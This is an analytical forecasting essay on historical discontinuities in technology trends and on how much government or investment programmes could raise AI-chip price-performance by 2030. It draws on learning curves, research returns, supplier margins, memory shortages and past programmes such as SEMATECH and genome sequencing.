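The most serious objection is that AI Impacts chose trends because someone suspected a jump. It started from about ninety suggestions and acknowledges that the resulting set is probably heavily skewed towards large discontinuities, so it treats its rate as a loose upper bound for trends in general. The bound isn't strict because AI Impacts examined some trends for only part of their history and left other cases unfinished. One unfinished case is genome sequencing, for which *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* reports at least a moderate discontinuity.

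Sempere's sample is the best reply to this objection, and its stricter rate is close to AI Impacts' 0.1%. That agreement is partly luck because it depends on his guess of one-third. His classifications are also quick personal judgements, and some describe the start of a new activity, such as powered flight, with no established trend to break. Removing aviation, spaceflight and the polymerase chain reaction would leave nine big discontinuities and lower the 0.27% rate to about 0.2%.

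Another objection is that a researcher can usually find some measure that jumps, or a curve that makes the jump disappear. The first telegraph was a 2,085-year jump for a message of 140 characters, but a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fits the earlier ships better. Choosing the measure before the outcome, as with M, removes much of this freedom. It also makes a jump less likely than in trends that researchers picked after seeing the jumps.

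Sparse early data can also create false jumps. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 appear more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, possibly because nobody recorded the machines before them. The robustness test removes most such cases, but it relies on one researcher's judgement and could also remove real breaks that were poorly recorded. Grace would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three of the ten robust events. A change of three would alter the rate by about a third, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

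AI Impacts calls the base rate of large discontinuities "extremely low", while Grace concluded that they are more common than she had thought. These statements are compatible, because a rate of 0.1% per trend per year would be negligible in a five-year forecast of one trend but would produce about one large discontinuity a year among a thousand trends.

### Breaks in computing hardware

None of the 38 trends measures computing per dollar. The two that concern AI are chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and neither had a jump equal to ten years of progress. Progress in chess was so smooth that a point only four years ahead of the trend stands out.

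For processors, the best candidate for a break in the trend is the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern integrated circuits practical. Sempere lists it as a possible big discontinuity, but the economist William Nordhaus's data on the cost of computing show practically the same rate of progress before and after its invention in 1959. Early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they later replaced, so their advantages arrived gradually.

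The move to GPUs resembles the first Atlantic flight. When AI researchers began to train neural networks on graphics hardware, they gained years of progress in that hardware at once. A tenfold gain from such a switch would equal 6.8 years of progress at 40% annual growth. A forecaster can look for a similar pattern today by tracking hardware that is improving quickly but can't yet run AI programs well.

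NVIDIA's tensor cores caused a jump that is easier to measure. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the 2016 P100 performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the V100, released a year later, performs about 112 trillion. That 5.9-fold gain equals 5.3 years of progress at 40% a year. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a jump of 4.3 years, well short of AI Impacts' threshold.

For the worked case, though, this is the most relevant break in the section. It was about four times the normal yearly gain and happened within the 18-year record of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. One such event in 18 years suggests a rate of about 6% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.3% to 26%. Average price-performance probably rose less sharply, because the V100 cost more than the P100 and buyers did not all switch at once. Still, a jump of this size would be very surprising if yearly changes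 had a standard deviation of only 0.3. This is a good reason to take seriously the wider version of the baseline, in which K is 0.45 and M has a 6% chance of exceeding 50.

Chips built only for Bitcoin mining, which began to replace GPUs in 2013, went further. They perform one fixed calculation, so their designers could remove everything it didn't need, and their gain in performance per dollar may well have exceeded the 29-fold gain needed for a ten-year jump at 40% annual growth. AI programs need more flexible chips, and AI-chip designers have already used tensor cores to get some of the gain from specialization. A chip that ran only one AI model could still achieve part of the gain seen in Bitcoin mining, but it would raise M only if many buyers wanted that model.

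### Testing for a break in ten yearly points

Statistical tests can replace judging by eye whether a point is discontinuous. They work best on yearly changes in the logarithm of price-performance, because most of them assume independent errors. When applied to the levels of a random walk, they often detect breaks that are only accumulated shocks.

The Chow test suits a break whose date the forecaster knows in advance. It fits one model to the whole record and separate models to the years before and after the break, then asks whether the split reduces the squared errors by more than chance would:

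F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) ÷ (n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors for the single model, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two parts, n is the number of observations and k is the number of parameters in each model. Ten yearly prices give nine changes (n = 9), and a model with only an average growth rate has one parameter (k = 1), so F must exceed 5.59 to be significant at the 5% level.

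The CUSUM test doesn't require the date of a suspected break. It predicts each change from the earlier ones and adds up the errors. If growth is stable, the total should fluctuate around zero. The test is good at detecting a persistent shift that occurs early in a long record. With nine changes, the total has to reach about eight standard deviations by the last year to indicate a break, so the test has almost no chance of detecting a recent jump.

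The Bai-Perron method looks for several breaks at unknown dates. It tries every way of dividing the record, keeps the division with the smallest sum of squared errors, and adds another break only if the fit improves enough. If each part must contain at least three changes, a record of nine changes has only four possible dates for a single break and one possible arrangement of two breaks. The method's usual significance levels also come from theory that applies to long records.

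Suppose K is 0.3, price-performance makes a level jump in one year, and the forecaster compares that year's change with the other eight. If the forecaster named the year beforehand, the jump has to be about 2.8-fold on top of normal growth for an 80% chance of a significant result. If the forecaster searches all nine years and corrects for the search, the jump has to be about fivefold, so a tripling could easily go unnoticed.

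Slope changes are even harder to detect. If the growth rate shifts after the fifth of the nine yearly changes, it has to rise from 40% to about 170% a year for the test to have the same 80% chance of detecting the shift, even when the forecaster knows its date. The test would miss a rise to 100% a year about two times in three.

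## Working out how much investment can lower the price of computing

Past breaks are too few and too varied to show what a programme would do to AI chips, so a forecaster has to estimate the effect from the ways money can change a chip's price. Manufacturers learn from producing more, researchers improve designs and factories, buyers can avoid the supplier's profit, designers can drop functions that AI doesn't need, and a government can pay part of the bill. A surge in demand can also push prices up. For a programme starting at the beginning of 2027, the calculations below multiply M by between 0.86 and 3.0, with a central value of 1.24.

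### Learning through production

If unit cost falls by a fraction L with each doubling of cumulative production, n extra doublings multiply price-performance by

(1 − L)^(−n)

With a 20% learning rate and two extra doublings, price-performance improves by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.8², or 1.56. Two extra doublings mean that manufacturers have made four times as many chips as they would have without the programme.

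Quadrupling chip output from 2027 to 2030 would cost an extra $5.2 trillion at current prices. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, or about $430 billion a year, and at that rate buyers would already spend $1.7 trillion over those four years. A programme that bought $300 billion of chips a year, about 1% of US GDP, would raise output by 70%, or 0.77 of a doubling, and improve price-performance by a factor of 1.19. This overstates the gain, because it ignores chips made before 2027 and any growth in ordinary purchases.

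The 20% learning rate might also overstate how much production lowers costs. Suppose production has no effect on costs, and general technical progress cuts them by 18% a year. Demand grows 22% a year at constant prices and rises another 1% for each 1% fall in price. Production then grows 49% a year, and a chart of cost against cumulative production shows costs falling 29% with each doubling. If a government relied on this chart and bought huge numbers of chips, its purchases would not lower their cost.

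*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses US military production in the Second World War to separate the effects of experience and time on costs. The military ordered what it needed for the battlefield, so low prices did little to drive demand. US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and an official review in 1943 stated that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production also rose and fell sharply instead of growing steadily, which made the two effects easier to tell apart. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and fell steeply by the following spring, but labour hours per car kept falling.

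Their model of unit cost is

c(t) = c₀ × Z(t)^(−b) × e^(−at)

Z is cumulative production, b is the effect of experience, and a is the rate of progress that would have happened anyway. They estimated b and a from three sets of data: monthly labour hours for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late unit costs for 523 military products; and ten indices of contract prices. When experience was the only explanatory variable, the labour data showed the familiar 20% fall with each doubling of cumulative production. The table shows the results from their preferred model, which also includes a time trend.

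| Data | Cost fall per doubling | Share of the decline due to the time trend | Gain from two extra doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 14% | 33% | 1.35 |
| Unit costs | 4% | 60% | 1.08 |
| Contract prices | 7% | 54% | 1.16 |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes, as its earlier draft did, that experience and the general trend contributed about equally. The lower two rows are probably the better guide to chip prices, because labour is only one part of cost and most of the labour data came from the fast-improving aircraft industry.

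Even these smaller effects are uncertain. When Lafond and colleagues let each type of procurement have its own time trend, they found no effect of experience on contract prices, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original result. They also had no monthly data on research, so their estimates of learning may include some of the benefits of research. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas AI chips change every year or two, and a new design may make some of the old experience useless.

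*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) studied aircraft plants that were already producing near capacity. The government tended to send orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest, so in a simple comparison, an efficient plant's extra orders could look like the cause of its efficiency. Ilzetzki avoided this by predicting each production line's output from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants. A national shift from fighters to bombers, for example, depended on military strategy, not any single plant's performance.

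Total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rose by about a third of a percent for each extra 1% of demand. If that relationship held for large changes, doubling demand would raise productivity by 26%. Plants that had used their capital most intensively at the start of the war gained about twice as much as the others. They adopted production-line methods, gave more work to outside suppliers and tried to reduce absenteeism.

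This is encouraging for a programme that starts during a shortage, but the largest wartime improvement was the move from building aircraft almost by hand to mass production, a change chip factories made decades ago. The two studies also disagree about how long gains last. Ilzetzki finds that the effect of past production fades quickly after accounting for current production, while Lafond and colleagues find that current production hardly matters after accounting for past production. Ilzetzki warns that the two effects are hard to separate. If current demand drives the gain, it could disappear when the programme stops buying.

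When a burst of purchases increases production, manufacturers learn from the extra output, which causes a one-time drop in price relative to the existing trend. The effect shrinks as later production makes the burst a smaller share of the total. To make prices keep falling faster than the trend, an investment programme would have to keep production growing faster than it otherwise would.

### Research

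Economists describe the link between research and progress with an idea production function. *GATE* uses this version for hardware:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

H is hardware price-performance, R is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If λ is below 1, doubling spending less than doubles the growth rate, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work or compete to hire the same engineers. If φ is positive, improvements become harder to find as the technology advances.

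The best-known evidence of diminishing returns comes from Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a given area of chip about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that sustaining this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, transistor density kept growing about 35% a year only because research effort rose as fast as research productivity fell. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the yearly fall in productivity at 6.8%. If λ is 1, dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a φ of about 0.19.

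With those values, 40% annual growth requires research to increase by nearly 7% a year, or 39% over five years. The baseline therefore already includes considerably more research by 2030, and a programme would have to add to that.

To find the effect of doubling research for five years, let x be 5.38^φ, where 5.38 is the baseline improvement over the same period. Solving the production function gives

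gain = [(1 + 2^λ(x − 1)) ÷ x]^(1/φ)

The table also shows the gain by the end of 2030 if research doubles at the start of 2027 and takes two years to reach the chips on sale. The two-year delay is an assumption, and it may be too short for new manufacturing methods. *GATE* puts the time from starting to build a chip factory to production at 1.6 to 2.2 years, and the research has to come first.

| λ | φ | λ ÷ φ | Gain over five years, no delay | Gain by the end of 2030, 2027 start |
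|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.077 | 1.8 | 1.17 | 1.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.093 | 4.3 | 1.63 | 1.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.077 | 5.2 | 1.64 | 1.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.056 | 7.1 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 1.81 |

The ratio λ ÷ φ is the usual returns parameter. A permanent doubling of research would eventually lead to a level 2^(λ/φ) times the old trend, which is 20 times if the ratio is 4.3 and 137 times if it is 7.1. However, reaching those levels would take decades, so varying the ratio across this range barely changes M. The forecast depends much more on λ, which sets how strongly progress responds at first.

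λ is also the less certain number. *GATE* bases its 0.4 loosely on research into Stockfish, a chess program, because that research had by far the best data. It then multiplies this by 0.35 to account for how much more research extra money can buy, which gives 0.14. This adjustment makes sense if skilled people are scarce and extra money mostly raises their pay. It may be too pessimistic if AI systems can do more of the work by 2029, since a programme could then buy more research without hiring many more engineers. The central case below uses 0.4 for this reason, although 0.14 is reasonable for anyone who expects a shortage of skilled people to keep limiting research.

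Doubling research spending would cost less than buying enough chips for even one extra doubling of production. *GATE* starts from the largest companies' 2022 budgets and estimates that the world spends about $100 billion a year on hardware research. The figure is probably higher now, since NVIDIA's operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion in its latest quarter, 57% more than a year earlier.

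Extra research changes the slope of the trend while it continues. The growth rate rises by a factor of 2^λ, then slowly returns towards its old value as new ideas get harder to find.

### Buying without the supplier's margin

If a supplier's gross margin falls from m₀ to m₁ and production cost stays the same, price-performance rises by

(1 − m₁) ÷ (1 − m₀)

NVIDIA's latest margin was 74.8%, so selling its chips at production cost would multiply price-performance by 1 ÷ 0.252, or 3.97. That price would leave no money to design the next chip. Operating expenses were 7.9% of revenue, and a price that also covered them would multiply price-performance by 3.0. The estimates for Google's TPU v6e imply that Broadcom earns a margin of about 57%. If NVIDIA lowered its margin to that level, price-performance would rise by a factor of 1.7.

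A company's margin can fall without its prices falling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* attributes the expected fall in NVIDIA's margin to 71–72% to higher costs, which the company is absorbing on orders whose prices were already agreed. The formula would count this as a gain of about 13%, even though those customers pay the same as before. NVIDIA also plans new pricing for its next fiscal year to recover some of the cost.

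Governments have limited suppliers' profits on a large scale before. Ilzetzki notes that US law had capped aircraft makers' mark-ups at 4% by the end of the Second World War. A 4% mark-up on NVIDIA's production costs would give a 3.8-fold gain in price-performance. Lafond and colleagues report that renegotiating 118,000 wartime contracts saved the government about $3 billion. They point out that suppliers had little incentive to cut costs when the final price depended on what they had spent.

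M averages over all buyers, so a discount for one programme has a smaller effect. If the programme buys a share q of all computing performance and its price-performance is k times normal, the average rises by

1 ÷ (1 − q + q/k)

With q at 20% and k at 1.7, price-performance improves by a factor of only 1.09. If half of all performance sold at a price that covered only production and operating expenses, the factor would be 1.50. Either gain would be a one-time jump in price-performance. A government could achieve it within months by imposing a price, but designing its own chips would take years.

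### Specialised chips

Specialisation makes arithmetic cheaper but saves little on memory, which AI models need in large amounts whichever chip runs them. If memory is a fraction s of production cost and specialisation makes everything else k times cheaper, the overall gain is

1 ÷ [s + (1 − s)/k]

In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, supercomputing researcher Satoshi Matsuoka (2026) puts memory at 40–50% of the cost of an AI chip's components. Matsuoka argues that a company with its own chips avoids the designer's margin but still pays the high price of memory. If memory's share, s, is 45% and its price stays fixed, cutting the cost of everything else to a third gives an overall gain of 1.58 times, and cutting it to zero gives only 2.2 times.

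In his model, a new company that designs its own chips and installs them in a new data centre has a 25% chance of success, a 34% chance of a mediocre result and a 41% chance of a loss. These figures depend heavily on his scenario assumptions, and a government could accept losses that would bankrupt a company. They are still a reason not to count on specialised chips by 2030.

M could also rise because designers put less memory on each chip. ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* relays reports that NVIDIA is considering shorter memory stacks for its Rubin Ultra chip. Each chip would have about a third less high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast, stacked kind that AI chips use, so the same supply would be enough for 50% more chips. Peak operations per dollar might improve, but a large model would need more chips just to fit in memory.

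A successful specialised chip produces a one-time gain in price-performance, because a designer can remove an unneeded function only once. Finding such a design takes research, so the worked case counts the gain under research and doesn't add it again.

### Subsidy

If a government pays a fraction s of the price, buyers get 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as much computing for their own money. A 50% subsidy on a $40,000 chip doubles the buyer's price-performance, but the chip still costs $40,000, half of which now comes from taxpayers. Making it takes the same labour, silicon and electricity as before. A 50% subsidy on everything NVIDIA's data-centre business sells would cost about $215 billion a year at the latest quarter's rate of sales.

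A subsidy on purchases lasts only as long as the payments, so it is a temporary deviation from the trend. The way the government pays determines whether the subsidy appears in M. If it gives rebates to buyers, order values and reported prices still show the full $40,000, but if it pays the supplier to charge less, they show $20,000. The worked case excludes both kinds of subsidy, because otherwise a government could raise M as far as it liked without making computing cheaper to produce.

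### When extra demand raises prices

All these calculations assume that the programme can get chips without driving up their price. An elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity that sellers supply or buyers demand when the price changes by 1%. If demand rises by a factor D, a simple estimate of the price effect is

price multiplier = D^(1/(supply elasticity + demand elasticity))

The memory market of 2026 shows how large that effect can be. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites the research firm Counterpoint as finding that DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter while shipments rose only about 4%, so revenue per unit rose about 4.5-fold. If producers' costs and capacity were otherwise unchanged, the supply elasticity was only about 0.03. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, an extra 10% of demand would raise the price by about 20%. Memory buyers would also keep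 only about 5% of a small subsidy, with the rest going to memory makers.

Memory prices are now rising more slowly. According to ITHome, the market research firm TrendForce estimates that DRAM contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third. The average across all DRAM probably rose by less than 40%, because total revenue grew only 24.5% in the third quarter, to $192.6 billion, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. TrendForce forecasts fourth-quarter increases of 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). UDN attributes part of the slowdown to price caps in long-term contracts, which cover nearly half of purchases.

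Even if DRAM prices rise more slowly, they will still be very high. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), imply a further rise of 8% to 31% over the year. Matsuoka doesn't expect new memory factories to make a meaningful difference until 2027–2028, and cites a warning from the leaders of SK hynix, a large memory maker, that the shortage could last until 2030.

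TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory's share growing from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. These figures imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027. The 68% looks high, because capital spending also covers buildings, power equipment and the rest of each chip. But even if memory's share were much smaller, a large part of the added spending would go to more expensive memory.

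Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, and that demand still exceeds supply. An investment programme that only placed more orders would compete with NVIDIA for the same memory.

Electricity is another constraint, and Matsuoka says nearly all data-centre sites are short of it. By his figures, a 100-megawatt site can run about 110,000 of NVIDIA's H100s or 43,000 of its newer Rubin chips, after allowing for cooling and other overheads. The Rubins would together move about 2.2 times as much data as the H100s. An owner who can't get more power will therefore pay extra for efficient chips, which helps suppliers keep prices high. M excludes electricity bills but includes the higher chip prices that result from scarce power.

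Building supply faster also costs more. *GATE* assumes that the average cost of new computing capacity, relative to very slow expansion, is

[(1 + az)^χ − 1] ÷ (χaz)

Here z is the year's new capacity as a fraction of the existing stock, a sets how soon bottlenecks appear, and χ sets how steeply costs rise. *GATE* uses values of χ above 2. With a at 1 and χ at 2.5, a unit of capacity costs 1.4 times as much when the stock grows by half in a year and 1.9 times as much when it doubles. The formula is a modelling assumption, but it shows why a programme would probably get more capacity for its money by spreading its orders over four years than by spending everything in the first.

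In Matsuoka's scenarios, the cost of an operation falls 25% a year if memory prices return to normal from 2028, but only 10% a year if the shortage lasts. Over five years, those rates correspond to an M of 4.2 and 1.7. He assumed both rates, but the two values of M differ by a factor of 2.5, which is larger than most of the gains above. A programme that ended the memory shortage could therefore improve price-performance more than one that bought chips. Either way, the price effect should fade as new factories open, making it a temporary deviation, but it could easily persist to the end of 2030.

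### The effect on the worked case

The programme in the worked case runs from the start of 2027 through 2030. The table multiplies the effects of the routes to give the programme's overall effect on M, compared with a future without it.

| Route | Shape | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Level jump | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Research, including specialised chips | Slope change | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.81 |
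| Lower margins | Level jump | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| Subsidy | Temporary deviation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Higher prices from extra demand | Temporary deviation | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| **Combined effect** | | **0.86** | **1.24** | **3.0** |
| Median of M with the programme | | 4.6 | 6.7 | 16 |

All three cases double research spending, with λ at 0.14, 0.4 and 1. In the low and central cases, the programme also adds 25% to demand for chips. In the low case, the elasticities of demand and supply are both 0.5, so prices rise 25% and output rises 12%. The central case raises the supply elasticity to 2, so prices rise 9% and output rises 20%. In the high case, factories expand quickly enough to supply 70% more chips without raising prices. These elasticities are guesses for 2030, when producers will have had several years to add capacity. The learning rates are the three wartime estimates of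 4%, 7% and 14%.

In the low case, the programme makes computing more expensive because it mostly adds buyers to a market still short of memory. This could realistically happen if a government measures success by how many chips it owns.

The effects of the routes can be multiplied only if each route changes something different. The high case uses a 14% learning rate, not the 44% implied by the transistor data, because much of the fall in transistor costs came from research, which the table counts separately. The high case also leaves suppliers enough margin to cover their operating expenses, so the programme's research money adds to their own research spending rather than replacing it. No case combines a large cut in margins with a severe shortage, because such a cut is unlikely when suppliers have the most power over prices.

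The low and high values are therefore not the ends of a 90% range. Reaching 3.0 requires research to respond as strongly as λ = 1 implies, buyers to avoid most of the supplier's margin on half of all performance sold, and factories to keep up with demand. A forecaster who accepts the central case but prefers *GATE*'s λ of 0.14 would use 1.08 instead of 1.24.

The start date matters about as much. If the programme begins at the start of 2028, its research has only one year to affect the chips on sale by the end of 2030, and the central effect falls to 1.12. If it begins in 2029, the research comes too late to affect those chips, and the higher prices from extra demand cancel nearly all of the gain from learning and lower margins.

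## Judging how likely a strategic programme is and what it would achieve

A programme large enough to have the effects estimated above has about an 8% chance of starting in 2027 or 2028, though anything from 2% to 24% is defensible. Governments fund chip technology quite often, but they have never done so on that scale. Most of the money now going into AI hardware buys chips that already exist.

The table compares yearly growth in price-performance before and after five past efforts. The DRAM rates are converted from price declines in *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018), and the microprocessor rates from those in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004). The sequencing costs come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, and the solar figures are rough.

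| Programme | Public money | Product | Growth before | Growth after | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI project, 1976–80 | About ¥30 billion | DRAM | 84% (1974–80) | 77% (1980–85) | Japanese firms invested heavily in mass production |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | ¥54 billion | Microprocessors | 60% (1975–85) | 36% (1985–94) | Trade disputes, then a surge in demand for PCs |
| SEMATECH, 1987–96 | About $100 million a year | DRAM | 21% (1990–95) | 86% (1995–99) | Trade disputes eased and Intel caught up |
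| German and Chinese solar support, from 2000 | Roughly €100 billion in Germany | Solar panels | Almost none (2003–08) | About 40% (2008–12) | A silicon shortage ended |
| US sequencing grants, from 2004 | Just over $200 million | Human genomes | About 50% (2001–07) | About 450% (2007–11) | Private firms launched new machines |

### Japan's two projects

In 1976 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a four-year project on very large scale integration (VLSI), the technology for putting huge numbers of transistors on one chip. MITI wanted Japanese computer makers to match IBM's next machines. *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) reports that MITI paid 30 billion yen and five companies together paid the same amount. MITI's successor, METI, gives a total of about 73 billion yen, including 29 billion from the government. Researchers from rival companies worked together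 on lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, and on the quality of silicon crystals.

The project's reputation rests mainly on Japan's share of world chip sales, which METI reports rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. But the price-performance of memory grew slightly more slowly from 1980 to 1985 than from 1974 to 1980. The project ran during the earlier period, but METI counts sales of products based on its results starting in 1983, so most of any benefit should appear in the later period. Nobody can observe whether progress would have slowed further without the project.

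Flamm's *Measurement of DRAM Prices* (1993) describes how memory prices, after falling for twenty years, abruptly stopped falling in 1987 and then rose substantially. By then Intel and other American firms had given up making DRAM, and trade disputes were disrupting the market. A programme can therefore win an industry for one country without making the product cheaper for the world, and M measures only the effect on world prices.

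Even the gain in market share has other possible causes. Sigurdson credits Japanese companies' quality control and their willingness to invest income from other businesses. He also reports that some company insiders thought the project helped only equipment makers. The project's planners expected chipmakers to need electron beams to print finer circuits in the 1980s, but optical lithography improved enough to make the change unnecessary.

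MITI made a larger bet of this kind with its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* puts the project's cost at about 54 billion yen over 11 years and lists five models of parallel computer, one with 512 processors. According to a June 1992 *New York Times* report, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Cheaper general-purpose computers had overtaken the specialised machines.

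The project trained many engineers, but it probably had no effect on the price of computing by 1992. Hardly anyone used its machines, so the slowdown in microprocessors after 1985 isn't evidence that the project did harm. An AI-hardware programme would also risk building machines that few people use, because it would have to choose a design years before knowing which AI models people would want to run.

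### SEMATECH and the two-year cycle

SEMATECH provides better evidence that public money can change the trend. American chipmakers, alarmed by Japan's success, formed this research consortium in 1987 to improve manufacturing. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003) puts its budget at $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. In 1992 the consortium adopted a plan to shorten the time between generations of manufacturing technology. Federal funding ended in fiscal 1996, and the members then contributed more than they had before.

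In the mid-1990s, new generations began to arrive every two years instead of every three. Flamm traces the change to an industry roadmap, sponsored by SEMATECH, that set dates for makers of lenses, chemicals and machines to have their parts of the next generation ready. Each generation halves the silicon area per transistor, while the cost of processing a given area stays roughly constant. Price-performance therefore grows by 2^(1/3) − 1, or 26% a year, on a three-year cycle and by 2^(1/2) − 1, or 41% a year, on a two-year cycle. After five years, price-performance on the two-year cycle is 1.78 times what it would be on the three-year cycle. The two-year cycle lasted until about 2014, long after the federal money stopped.

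Flamm notes that Intel had fallen behind the memory makers in manufacturing and was already adopting a new generation every two years to catch up. It was three years behind in 1991 and level by 1997. The rest of the industry might have followed Intel's pace without a roadmap, so SEMATECH may not deserve all the credit for the acceleration. If it deserves credit for half, measured in logarithms, its five-year effect falls from a factor of 1.78 to 1.33.

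We can't settle the question from memory prices. DRAM price-performance grew 21% a year from 1990 to 1995 and 86% a year from 1995 to 1999, a much bigger increase than the shorter, two-year cycle explains. Growth then slowed to 41% a year until early 2005, although the two-year cycle continued. Farmer and Lafond's measure of year-to-year volatility, K, is 0.38 for DRAM. At that volatility, chance alone gives the difference in average annual log growth between neighbouring five-year periods a standard deviation of about 0.24. The acceleration after 1995 was 0.43. A difference at least that large would occur by chance in about 8% of comparisons, and the record from 1974 to 1999 contains four, so the chance of finding at least one is higher.

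Three formal evaluations of SEMATECH looked at outcomes other than the price of computing. Irwin and Klenow, in *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, tested whether SEMATECH led its members to spend more on research that benefits the whole industry or let them avoid duplicating each other's work. Flamm and Wang report that the study found a small, marginally statistically significant fall in members' research spending, which Irwin and Klenow took as a sign of less duplication. Flamm and Wang dispute that reading, because firms that coordinate their research can also end up spending less. The other two studies examined members' returns and share prices.

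Programmes with similar aims can have very different results. The Joint European Submicron Silicon Initiative (JESSI), Europe's response to Japan, ran from 1989 to 1996. Its initial budget was about $3.5 billion, which its backers later cut to $2.4 billion. Firms and institutes paid half, and public bodies paid the rest. Sigurdson concludes that JESSI's contribution was not significant relative to its cost, and Europe's share of the chip market fell in the first half of the 1990s.

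### Solar panels and gene sequencing

Support for solar power worked mainly through demand. From 2000, Germany guaranteed solar owners a high price for their electricity for twenty years, and Chinese firms later built huge factories with help from local governments and state banks. Panel prices barely fell between 2003 and 2008 because purified silicon was scarce. They then dropped by about three-quarters in four years as new silicon plants opened and manufacturers competed for customers.

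Much of that drop returned prices to their long-run trend of falling about 10% a year. The subsidies probably helped the trend last longer, since few people would have bought panels without them. But production, research and cheaper materials also contributed, and we can't tell from prices alone how much each did. The closest parallel for AI chips is the memory shortage, whose end could bring several years of very fast progress that have little to do with any programme.

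After October 2007, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell much faster than before. It was about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in October 2007 and less than $8,000 in October 2011. At the earlier rate, it would have fallen about 5.5-fold between 2007 and 2011, but it fell about 900-fold. The National Human Genome Research Institute had begun a series of grants in 2004 with the goal of a $1,000 genome.

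The grants supported some of the groups that developed the new methods, but private investors paid for much of the work. The first of the new machines went on sale in 2005, and the break appears in late 2007 partly because the institute's own sequencing centres switched to them then. The new machines ran millions of reactions in parallel, while the old ones ran at most a few hundred. AI chips already do most of their work in parallel, so the same gain isn't available to them.

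Of these six efforts, including JESSI, only sequencing was followed by a rise in price-performance far above trend. One in six is too high to use as a forecast. People remember sequencing because its cost collapsed, so the sample is biased towards success, and a comparable advance in chips would also have to reach the market by 2030. The worked case therefore keeps 1.24 as the central effect of a programme starting in 2027 and uses a judgement-based 5% chance that such a programme would multiply M by more than 3.

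### Where today's money goes

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after their first-quarter results. This is about 2.4% of US GDP, nearly five times the share that Cotra gave for the Manhattan Project and Apollo. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that the four companies put 44% of their capital spending into AI servers in 2024 and projects 57% for 2025. At those shares, between $320 billion and $415 billion of the 2026 total would go to AI servers, and the rest to buildings, power equipment and other hardware. Almost all of this spending pays for existing designs, and much of it is ordinary commercial investment.

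Their in-house chips are more relevant. Dean estimates that in 2024 Google, with its TPUs, spent $22,000 for each H100's worth of computing it added, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI spent $36,000 to $39,000. For 2025, he projects a smaller gap, with Google spending $20,000 and the others $22,000 to $23,000, because the others move to Blackwell. He also expects leading AI companies to automate some chip design by 2027, but expects this to raise the average chip's efficiency only from 2.2 to 2.4 times an H100's, a gain of 9%.

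The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $39 billion for chip factories and $11 billion for research. The factory money mostly changes where firms make chips, and American factories cost more to build and run than Asian ones. If the research money adds $2.2 billion a year to the roughly $100 billion that *GATE* estimates the world spends, it would raise M by less than 1% under the previous section's central assumptions.

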